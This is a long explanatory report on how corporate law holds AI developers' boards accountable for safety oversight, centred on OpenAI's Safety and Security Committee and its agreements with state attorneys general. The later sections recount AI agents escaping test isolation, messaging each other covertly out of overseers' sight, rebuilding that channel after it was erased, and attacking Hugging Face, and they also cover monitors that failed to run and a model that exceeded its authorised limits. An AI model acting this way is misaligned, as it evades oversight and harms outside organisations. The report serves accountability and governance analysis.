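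The fund's first obstacle is that a board normally decides whether its company will sue. To take that decision away from the directors, the fund must give specific facts showing that at least half of them could not judge the matter impartially, here because they would probably be liable themselves. On a seven-member board, that means four directors. The fund must show this before it can use the court's powers to collect more evidence.

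Next, the fund tries to show that the board had no reporting system. If the board had no committee for model containment, no regular discussion of it and no rule about reporting escapes, the case looks much like Blue Bell's. The fund also has a good argument that containment is mission critical for a company that sells only models. A conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising could dispute that more easily.

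Now suppose the developer had a safety committee that heard one presentation about containment a year and a half before the accident and never returned to the subject. That looks like SolarWinds, and the fund would probably lose. Even if the committee did nothing to make the accident less likely, it would be good evidence that the directors had tried.

The fund could argue that the directors ignored red flags, but the directors never received the five reports, so they could not have consciously ignored them. News of escapes at other developers would probably not help the fund, because Glasscock gave little weight to general warnings about the industry. A letter from an outside auditor about one of the five escapes would help a great deal if the directors had read it and done nothing.

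A developer may also use one AI system to monitor another. The law professor Pierluigi Matera considers a related problem in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the monitor misses an escape, directors have no warning to ignore, and he does not think the failure alone should make them liable. But they may have to act on signs that the monitor is failing, such as fewer alerts while outside complaints increase.

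The fund must also connect the board's failure to the loss. That is fairly easy here, because the sixth escape followed five similar ones that a working system would have brought to the board. It could be harder in a real case because, as Bongiorno and colleagues point out, AI systems often operate as black boxes, so nobody may be able to explain why a model behaved as it did. The fund would at least avoid one weakness of the SolarWinds case, in which outside criminals did the damage. Here the company's own model broke in, much as Blue Bell's own ice cream carried the listeria.

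The break-in alone may not show that the developer broke the law, because computer intrusion crimes generally require intent and it is unclear whose intent counts when a model acts by itself. The fund would do better to find a rule that the company clearly broke, possibly one that the company wrote itself.

### Does breaking a safety framework count as breaking the law?

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty. Suppose the framework in the example promised that staff would report every escape to a board committee within a week. The company would have broken that promise five times, arguably violating the statute each time. The fund could then allege a violation of law, which was missing from the SolarWinds stockholders' case.

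The Meta case is a partial precedent. Meta's stockholders claimed that the directors had let the company break a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. That duty also began as something the company had agreed to, and it became enforceable. The case settled, so no judge ruled on the stockholders' argument after a full trial.

A defendant could argue that the penalty for breaking a framework is tiny beside a loss of $4 billion, but Blue Bell's losses also came mostly from the recall and shutdown, not fines. A better defense is that the directors never knew of the breaches. That would probably defeat a claim based on red flags, but it would not explain why they had no system for checking whether the company followed its own framework.

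Legal scholars differ over how much new AI rules change directors' duties. Matera, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the legal standard still requires bad faith and that AI changes only the evidence, making minutes of real discussions and clear rules for passing problems upwards more important. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, accept that the Act does not directly regulate boards, but argue that its expectations about oversight and advance risk assessment call into question the reasons for deferring to directors at all.

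Matera's view fits the Delaware cases better. A framework law will probably help stockholders when the framework contains a specific duty that the company plainly failed to carry out, but it will help them much less when the framework promises only "appropriate" oversight.

A law that addressed boards directly would have a larger effect. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, an article by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that listed companies must already have audit committees with charters and independent members, which gives directors a baseline for financial oversight. There is no equivalent baseline for overseeing AI. If a state required the safety committee that Fan and Nguyen propose, a board without one would be breaking the law before any accident happened.

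The White House Accord creates no such duty, but its committees could still affect these lawsuits. A committee that meets even occasionally makes it difficult to claim that the board had no system. But its members will also receive auditors' reports, and a serious finding in one is dated evidence of a red flag. Directors who set up the committee and then ignore its papers could be in more legal danger than directors who attended one briefing and heard nothing alarming.

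### Claims against executives

In the example, the managers who kept quiet seem more to blame than the directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. A head of security who knew about five escapes could therefore be a better target for a lawsuit than a director who knew of none.

But the board normally also decides whether to sue an officer. At Boeing, Zurn dismissed the claim against the officers because the stockholders had not shown that the directors were unable to bring it. Blue Bell's stockholder was more successful, because Strine doubted that one director could impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive's family. The director owed his whole career to the family, which had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Strine had this doubt even though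 the director had once voted against the chief executive on another matter. Similar doubts could arise at an AI developer whose directors are old friends or business partners of its founder.

### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation owe the same duty of oversight, and stockholders can bring the same claim. Stockholders can also claim that the directors failed to balance the interests they must weigh.

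The Delaware Code limits who may bring this second claim. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, sought a value of $1.4 trillion in its public offering and priced its shares at $83, according to Financial Times headlines from November 2026 listed by CLS Blue Sky Blog. At that value, 2% of the company would be worth $28 billion, but plaintiffs would need only $2 million in shares. That is about 24,100 shares, which even a fairly small pension fund could afford.

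The plaintiffs would still find it difficult to win, because the test the court applied in its July 2026 ruling is generous to directors. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of the damages shield. The plaintiffs might therefore get a court order about future conduct but no money. The board in the worked example would be in a weaker position than most, because it never considered the escapes and so made no decision for the court to defer to.

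A company can also agree to a stricter rule than balancing. OpenAI has agreed that directors of its public benefit corporation will consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions.

### Nonprofits and the attorney general

A nonprofit has no stockholders to sue on its behalf, so enforcement falls mainly to the attorney general of the state where it is incorporated or holds its assets. The attorney general represents the public's interest in the charity's purpose and can typically demand records, ask a court to remove directors and try to recover misused assets. California also lets a director or officer of a charity sue, as well as anyone else the state's attorney general authorises.

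An attorney general is in some ways in a stronger position than a stockholder, with no need to own shares, wait for the share price to fall, or first show that the board cannot be trusted with the claim. If a nonprofit controlled the developer in the example, the attorney general could investigate after the second escape, provided somebody reported it.

Enforcement against nonprofit directors depends on one public office, the attorney general's, which may have thousands of charities to supervise and little expertise in AI. Attorneys general can decline to act, and outsiders can rarely force them to. They are more used to cases about misspent donations than to judging whether a board asked enough questions about a security test. Courts also generally defer to the honest decisions of nonprofit directors.

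### Who cannot sue

Zurn began her Boeing opinion by acknowledging that the primary victims were the dead and their families, but the case concerned the company's loss. An oversight suit is derivative, meaning that a stockholder brings it on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The families therefore had to pursue Boeing by other routes.

The same would apply to an AI accident. The payments company in the example could sue the developer for its losses, and perhaps people who were unable to pay their bills could too. But none of them could sue the directors for failing to oversee the developer. The developer's employees and customers couldn't either, and neither could people who face the danger before anything has gone wrong. This is true even if the developer is a public benefit corporation.

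If a company becomes insolvent, its creditors gain a right to bring the company's claims, and victims to whom it owes compensation are creditors. Some people injured in the worst accidents might therefore eventually benefit from an oversight claim. They would share whatever could be recovered from the directors and their insurers, which would be very little compared with the damage from a catastrophe.

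Stockholders' oversight claims protect the public only if harm to outsiders also costs the company money. If a model contributes to an epidemic and nobody can trace its role, the developer may pay nothing, leaving its stockholders with no loss to sue over. These claims are also of little use before a disaster, because courts have almost always considered them only afterward.

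## How is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee set up?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. It oversees the models of OpenAI Group PBC, a company the Foundation controls, and can require the company to add safeguards to a model or hold back its release. The committee could only advise when the board created it in May 2024. Its present powers come from a board resolution of September 2024 and from agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract that is meant to bind the company to the committee's decisions.

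### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board had clear authority to dismiss him, because the nonprofit controlled the for-profit company and investors had no vote. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

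The directors could choose who ran the company, and no court had overruled them. But they could not make anyone work for the person they chose, and the company depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that since that month OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation, despite the nonprofit's formal control. One failed dismissal is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The directors had explained the dismissal so poorly that employees had little reason to side with them, and a board with a better case might have held out.

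Delaying a model, as a safety committee might, is also a smaller demand than replacing a chief executive. Employees who would resign to follow a dismissed leader might well accept three more weeks of testing. But if the company's leaders ignored the committee, the nonprofit's last resort would again be to replace them, and it could face the same revolt.

### From advice to oversight

OpenAI (2024) announced the first version of the committee on 28 May 2024, and also said that it had begun training its next frontier model. The committee was to make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. Six of the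 nine members therefore worked for the company they were reviewing. They knew its models well, but Altman was helping to advise the board on his own management.

The review led to a different committee, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, described as an "independent Board oversight committee". Neither Altman nor any other employee was a member. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and had joined the earlier committee in June.

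The new committee also had more power. The company's leaders would brief it on safety evaluations before major releases, and it would receive regular reports on models already in use. It would approve a new safety framework and could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns. However, it was to oversee launches "along with the full board", which could mean that the committee and the board could each delay a release, or that the committee needed the board's agreement. The directors had settled the actual terms a day earlier in a unanimous written consent, which directors sign instead of meeting.

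### Why the attorneys general came into it

Three months later, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left the committee with little to oversee. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and a former employee who campaigned against the plan, quotes the proposal. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

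The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds assets, could have objected to the company's recapitalization plan. Under pressure from them, OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) describes an investigation of a year and a half and extensive negotiations. OpenAI's agreement with California is dated 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would not object either, in return for the commitments listed in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

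As Kolter told O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, the agreements largely confirm powers his committee already had. Before October 2025, the board could have withdrawn those powers by a private resolution. Now OpenAI has promised two state officials that the committee will keep them, so the officials can defend them too. The agreement with California ends only if both sides consent in writing.

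### Only the mission

Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's charter must require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work, benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role.

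Paragraph 8 is much stricter than the balancing Delaware expects of an ordinary public benefit corporation. In the earlier example of a profitable release that risked a catastrophe, directors bound by paragraph 8 would have to ignore the stockholders' $2 billion gain.

Directors can still present commercial arguments as arguments about the mission. A director could say in good faith that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or that the company needs revenue to pay for safety research. A court reading the minutes afterwards would find it hard to tell whether the director believed the argument or was thinking of the share price.

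The Foundation also has money at stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed. Paragraph 8 forbids the members to act on that incentive, but they will still know about it.

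The rule is also limited to safety and security issues. On other matters, such as how the company should lobby on AI laws, directors can weigh profit against the mission as usual.

### The approval right and the power to halt

Under paragraph 9, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. The company has its own board, and one corporation's committee has no automatic authority over another corporation. The memorandum therefore requires the company and the Foundation to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. The attorney general receives a copy of the contract and of any material amendment.

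"Effective" may mean only that the right has to work in practice. It could also mean that the contract never mentions approval but has much the same effect, for instance by requiring the company to submit releases for review and follow the committee's instructions. Only a true approval right would delay a launch if the committee had not finished its review.

Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC has a separate power to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can use this power even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. In the earlier example of two teams disputing a model's score, the SSC could hold the model back out of concern about the dispute itself, whereas a committee that could only enforce the framework would have to decide which team was right.

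Both attorneys general wrote about halting releases, but neither mentioned halting a training run or a model's use inside the company. That gap could be serious, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were running in an internal test. Paragraph 9 probably helps, because it describes oversight of "model development and deployment", and development should include training and testing. The wording of the contract determines whether the company has to ask before starting a risky training run.

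### What the chair sees, and who helps him

The chair of the SSC must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. Under paragraph 10, he may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about safety and security.

Kolter's access under this paragraph is no better than the directors'. In the earlier example of a model's escapes, managers told no director, so a chair with Kolter's rights would not have heard of them through the board. He would have had to learn of them from management's briefings to the committee or by asking the right question.

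If he had his own staff, they could ask such questions every day. Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. These terms are generous on paper, but the paragraph sets no budget and does not mention the committee or staff who work only for it.

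Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The group quotes testimony that Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may not have been thinking of the committee. The committee may also have help that OpenAI has not announced.

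Borrowed employees are only a partial substitute. They can explain a test result better than most outsiders, but the company decides their pay and promotion. A committee member who wants to know whether the company's testers were too lenient needs at least one technical adviser who does not report to the testers' boss.

### The second director

When the new structure began, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI justified the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This is partly persuasive, since two boards with no members in common could spend months disagreeing about who decides what. But the overlap also means the Foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves. Under paragraph 21, directors with both roles attend annual training on the duties of each.

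Paragraph 14 reduces the overlap slightly. At least one of the nonprofit's then-current directors, besides the chair, was to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, by late October 2026.

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The Foundation, which is the better source on its own appointment, says he is a non-voting observer at the company. A full seat on the company's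 board would have disqualified him under paragraph 14.

Whether Christiano satisfies that paragraph depends on the word "current". California's text seems to refer to someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. OpenAI apparently read the text that way at first, because it wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. "Current" could instead refer to someone who was a director when the deadline arrived, but then the word would add nothing. Delaware asked only that the nonprofit have two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board, and with Christiano it does.

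The stricter reading would have reduced the overlap between the two boards. Before Christiano joined, the Foundation had ten directors, nine of them also on the company's board. Making one of those nine a Foundation-only director would have left eight with both roles. Adding Christiano instead kept all nine in place, on a Foundation board of eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the agreements, accepts that his appointment met the minimum requirement but faults it for going no further. If these critics don't insist on the stricter reading, Bonta probably has little reason to. California's main aim was presumably a second director who owes nothing to the company's stockholders, and it got one with far more technical knowledge than most directors have.

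According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself, in his government role as a senior technical adviser, from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The footnote does not exclude him from the SSC's reviews. The recusals prevent an obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses some of his expertise.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but outsiders cannot yet judge most of his own committee's work this way.

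### Notice of changes

Paragraph 11 requires the Foundation to tell California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority, but sets no minimum notice period. Paragraph 19 requires at least 21 days' written notice of a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special rights as a shareholder, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review these decisions. Paragraph 19 does not cover a change to the SSC's authority unless it also involves one of these decisions, so the Foundation could apparently make such a change the day after giving notice.

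OpenAI also has to give only notice of the change, not obtain consent, so an attorney general who disliked it would have to persuade the company to drop it or go to court. Bonta has been willing to sue OpenAI. In November 2026 he brought a case against both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The laws cited at the top of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concern unfair business practices and public nuisance, not the memorandum. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If Bonta is right, even an official with subpoena power has struggled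 to get documents from OpenAI, which makes a duty only to give notice look weaker still.

### A release decision, from one board to the other

Suppose the disputed model belongs to OpenAI and is due to launch in nine days. Staff have tested it, a group of OpenAI's managers has advised the company's leaders that the safeguards are sufficient, and the leaders want to launch.

They may or may not take the question to the company's board, since a board can leave release decisions to executives. If they do, nine directors vote, and paragraph 8 allows those directors to consider only the mission. Kolter and Christiano can attend but cannot vote.

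The leaders also brief the SSC. If nobody has left since 2025, it has five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. A profile in Inside Philanthropy confirms that D'Angelo and Nakasone were still serving in 2026. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are also directors of the company, so they may vote for a launch and then have to decide whether the Foundation should allow it. Their duty on safety questions is the same in both roles, and they would need a new fact or argument to change their minds. This overlap weakens the second review, since much of its value comes from having different people do it.

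Unless the committee has its own voting rule, a majority decides. The three directors with both roles could then approve the launch over the objections of Kolter and Christiano, the committee's two machine learning researchers. To block it, Kolter and Christiano would need at least one of the three to vote with them. In 2025, when the committee had four members, the other three could have outvoted Kolter, so Christiano's arrival has made it easier for the independent side to win.

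If the committee refused to approve a launch and the company went ahead anyway, the company would be breaking its contract, and the Foundation could sue it or replace its directors. The Foundation's full board would make that decision. Nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company, so they would be deciding whether to sue a company they help run or remove themselves. If the Foundation did nothing, the attorneys general could step in.

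It is less clear what would happen if the Foundation's board sided with the company. Permanently revoking the committee's powers would be a material change that requires notice to California, but overruling it once, on one model, might not count as a change to its authority.

Investors also have some leverage over the company's directors. Not For Private Gain reads the charter as letting stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the new structure began, investors and employees, not counting the Foundation, held about 74% of the shares, enough to remove directors if nearly all of them agreed. They could use this power against a director they thought too cautious, but only the Foundation can appoint a replacement.

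### What OpenAI has not published

Most of these questions could be answered from three missing texts, including the written consent of September 2024 and the contract with the company. The written consent should show whether the committee can delay a release alone and how it votes. The contract should show whether "effective" approval means that silence blocks a launch, and whether training runs and internal use need approval. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, so at least one outsider can check it.

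The last is a definition of "safety and security", which both the approval right and the mission-only rule depend on. A model that could help to build a weapon is clearly a safety and security concern. A chatbot feature that makes lonely teenagers more dependent on it is a harder case, as is a contract with the military. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee's concerns range from cyberattacks and bioweapons to AI's effects on people's mental health. That is a broad view, but it is one chair's view, given in an interview, and the company could argue for a narrower one when a particular product was at stake.

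Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish documents on the committee's powers in 2025 and again in 2026. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the committee's papers may describe weaknesses in the company's security, but a definition or a voting rule would probably not help an attacker. OpenAI's planned stock market listing may lead to disclosure, because a company that sells shares to the public in the United States generally has to file its important contracts with the regulator, and a contract that lets another organisation block its products would surely count as important.

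### Which board would the accord's committee belong to?

Under the White House Accord, OpenAI promised an independent committee of "the board". But OpenAI has two boards, and the accord's quoted text does not specify which one.

The SSC is the obvious candidate. None of its members are executives, and it can already hold back a model while the company repairs a fault, a power that the accord leaves out. But the SSC is not part of the board of the company that builds the models and runs the controls, so a strict reader could insist on a committee of that company's own board. Paragraph 16 of the California memorandum requires the company to have an audit and risk committee made up only of independent directors, which might qualify.

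That choice would fit the accord's wording better but could work less well in practice. The auditors' reports would go to a committee that lacks the SSC's contractual power to stop a release, and the SSC might see them later or in summary. Kolter's right to attend the company's committee meetings would reduce this problem if he used it. The company's board also decides itself which of its directors count as independent. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

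OpenAI has already begun to act on the accord's promise of outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all evaluate or study AI models, and that it linked this work to the accord. The simplest way to connect their findings to a decision would be for both the Foundation and the company to designate the SSC and have the evaluators report directly to it.

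## How has OpenAI's committee used its powers?

By May 2026 the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, according to sworn testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter. Little else is public about how the committee has used its powers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the committee would oversee its investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs in the two months before. OpenAI presented the training pauses and release decisions that followed as the company's own.

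### Kolter's testimony

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the federal case in which Elon Musk claimed that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission. According to the 12 May transcript, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said it had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that the company had not pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), two reporters who covered the trial live, also recorded his statement about formal delays.

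Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence about the committee. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell O'Brien (2025) whether the committee had ever had to halt a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Declining to answer is harder for a witness in court, and lying under oath is a crime. But Kolter was also a director of the organisation that Musk was suing, and evidence that the nonprofit's committee had real power helped OpenAI's case.

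Musk's lawyers had limited room to press Kolter for details because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned them early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict adds nothing to Kolter's account because the jurors did not have to decide whether the committee does its job well.

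The quoted testimony does not identify the two models or explain when, why or for how long the committee wanted to delay them. At the time, the committee had existed in its present form for about 20 months, and outsiders do not know how many models it reviewed in that period. Two formal requests in ten reviews would suggest a fairly demanding committee, while two in a hundred would suggest a lenient one, or a company whose models were usually in good order before review.

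The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may accept the committee's authority and agree when it asks for more time, as they should. Or the committee may ask only for delays that managers will readily accept, such as a few more days to finish a report. Its members depend on management for information, and most also sat on the company's board, so they had some reason to avoid conflict. A case in which management objected and the committee prevailed would be much stronger evidence of its power, but no such case is public.

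The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal ones. The contract is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a launch has to wait for the committee's consent. But if a request for data before the final review held up a model, the company was in practice waiting for the committee to finish, as it would if the committee had a true approval right. Kolter did not say that the company always waits, and it could stop more easily if no contract requires it to wait.

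### What staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

The delays Kolter described all concerned models being prepared for release. OpenAI's most serious known incident began at an earlier stage, during training and testing. Over a weekend in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the weeks before the attack from OpenAI's own disclosures, an outside investigation and press reports. The dates are fairly reliable because most come from OpenAI.

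The first signs came in May. Models in training had found a way to reach the internet without permission. One of OpenAI's teams also noticed that agents working on separate tasks, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, were exchanging messages on an improvised board. They had been doing so since 12 May, the date of Kolter's testimony. The team did not understand the significance of what it had seen.

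There is no public evidence that the committee heard about the message board in May. It probably did not, because staff seldom tell directors about things the staff consider unimportant. Kolter is an observer at the company's board meetings, but he would not have heard about it there if nobody had told the company's directors either.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a cyber evaluation, a test of the models' hacking skills. They advised that stopping the test "was not required". By then, staff had recognised that something was wrong and had decided to carry on. Continuing a risky test is a safety and security decision by almost any definition, and the committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release. It is not known whether anyone asked the committee or told it afterwards.

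On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server, which erased the message board as a side effect, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another way to communicate within three days of losing the message board. The committee is not known to have heard about any of this. The restart would have been a convenient time to consult it, because the tests had already stopped and waiting another week would have caused relatively little disruption.

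The attack followed within days. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. Managers could not have warned the committee of an attack they did not know about. But OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". In March it had published an account of how it monitored agents inside the company. A director who read that account and asked which tests the monitors covered might have found the gap before July, but it is not known whether any committee member asked.

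The committee first appears in the public account on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack and said that the committee would oversee the investigation. "Oversee" could mean that members directed the investigators or that they received occasional briefings. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an independent investigation of how the agents had behaved. The committee is not known to have published any findings of its own.

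Giving the committee this role is also awkward. A full investigation would ask when directors first learned of the problem and what they did about it, and the committee's members are badly placed to ask this about themselves. Outside lawyers who reported to the attorneys general, for instance, would be better placed.

How badly the incident reflects on the committee depends on what its members knew. If somebody told them in June that agents were behaving suspiciously and they let the test continue, they made a serious mistake. If nobody told them, the immediate fault lies with management, but a committee that oversees safety processes should also make sure such news reaches it. The members' best defence would be that they had asked for such reports and staff had failed to send them.

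### California's version

In a November 2026 lawsuit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

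OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure deserves more trust than the others in the complaint because it comes from the company itself. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor. Still, a committee could read 80 short incident reports in an afternoon, and it would be useful to know how many OpenAI's committee received and when.

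Bonta is seeking injunctions and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties would be trivial for either defendant unless the court counted a very large number of violations. But he is suing the Foundation as well as the company, so he treats the nonprofit as accountable for the testing and not just as a shareholder in the company that did it.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes him as saying the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. He has a point about other labs, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests. But his reply does not help establish what OpenAI's directors knew.

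### Who decided on the pauses and releases?

OpenAI slowed or stopped its work several times after the attack. In August it paused many of the training and testing jobs that involved GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, until they met stricter security rules. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. This means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September.

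Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI has described these as decisions of the company. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, states that "we paused" training in September, "at a real competitive cost". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published earlier that month, also treats the pauses and the holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's choices. It says that the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI managers, "may" review the company's determinations and that the committee may oversee them. That wording does not show whether either body looked at any particular decision.

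If the committee has a working approval right, it must at least have allowed the release of Astra. This was probably the hardest release decision OpenAI had faced, because no earlier model had reached the Critical level and the company's safety framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level. No account of the committee's review is public, so outsiders do not know whether it attached conditions or asked for more time. Christiano joined the committee six days after the release began, so unless the membership had changed in some other way, Kolter was the only member when the release began who did not also sit on the company's board.

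OpenAI's silence about the committee's role in the pauses is weak evidence that management made these decisions mostly by itself. If the committee had played a large part, OpenAI had a good reason to say so, because two attorneys general had made the committee's powers a condition of the restructuring and one of them was investigating the company. But Kolter treats the committee's proceedings as confidential, and if members had privately insisted on a pause, the company might have announced it in much the same words. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would not like to hear that a nonprofit's committee could stop the company's largest training run.

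Christiano's appointment may not explain the change in September, even though the second pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra both came within three weeks of it. As the *OpenAI Report Card* notes, OpenAI disclosed several more safety incidents that month, and those could explain both decisions without him. Christiano wrote that developers should slow down "as necessary". He said he was encouraged that the committee's other members and the company's leaders took the risks seriously, and that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining. This is a rare comment from inside the committee, but he wrote it on the day he joined.

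Managers who stop dangerous work without waiting for directors are doing their job. But their decision reveals little about the committee, because its power to halt work matters most when managers want to continue.

### The assessment of September 2026

Five people at two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the fullest outside review of OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general. They published it in September 2026 under the name of their joint campaign, Not For Private Gain. They are not neutral, since the campaign opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan and OpenAI had a subpoena served on one of the five, Nathan Calvin, at his home during the Musk lawsuit. But they cite a source for most of their claims and credit OpenAI in several places.

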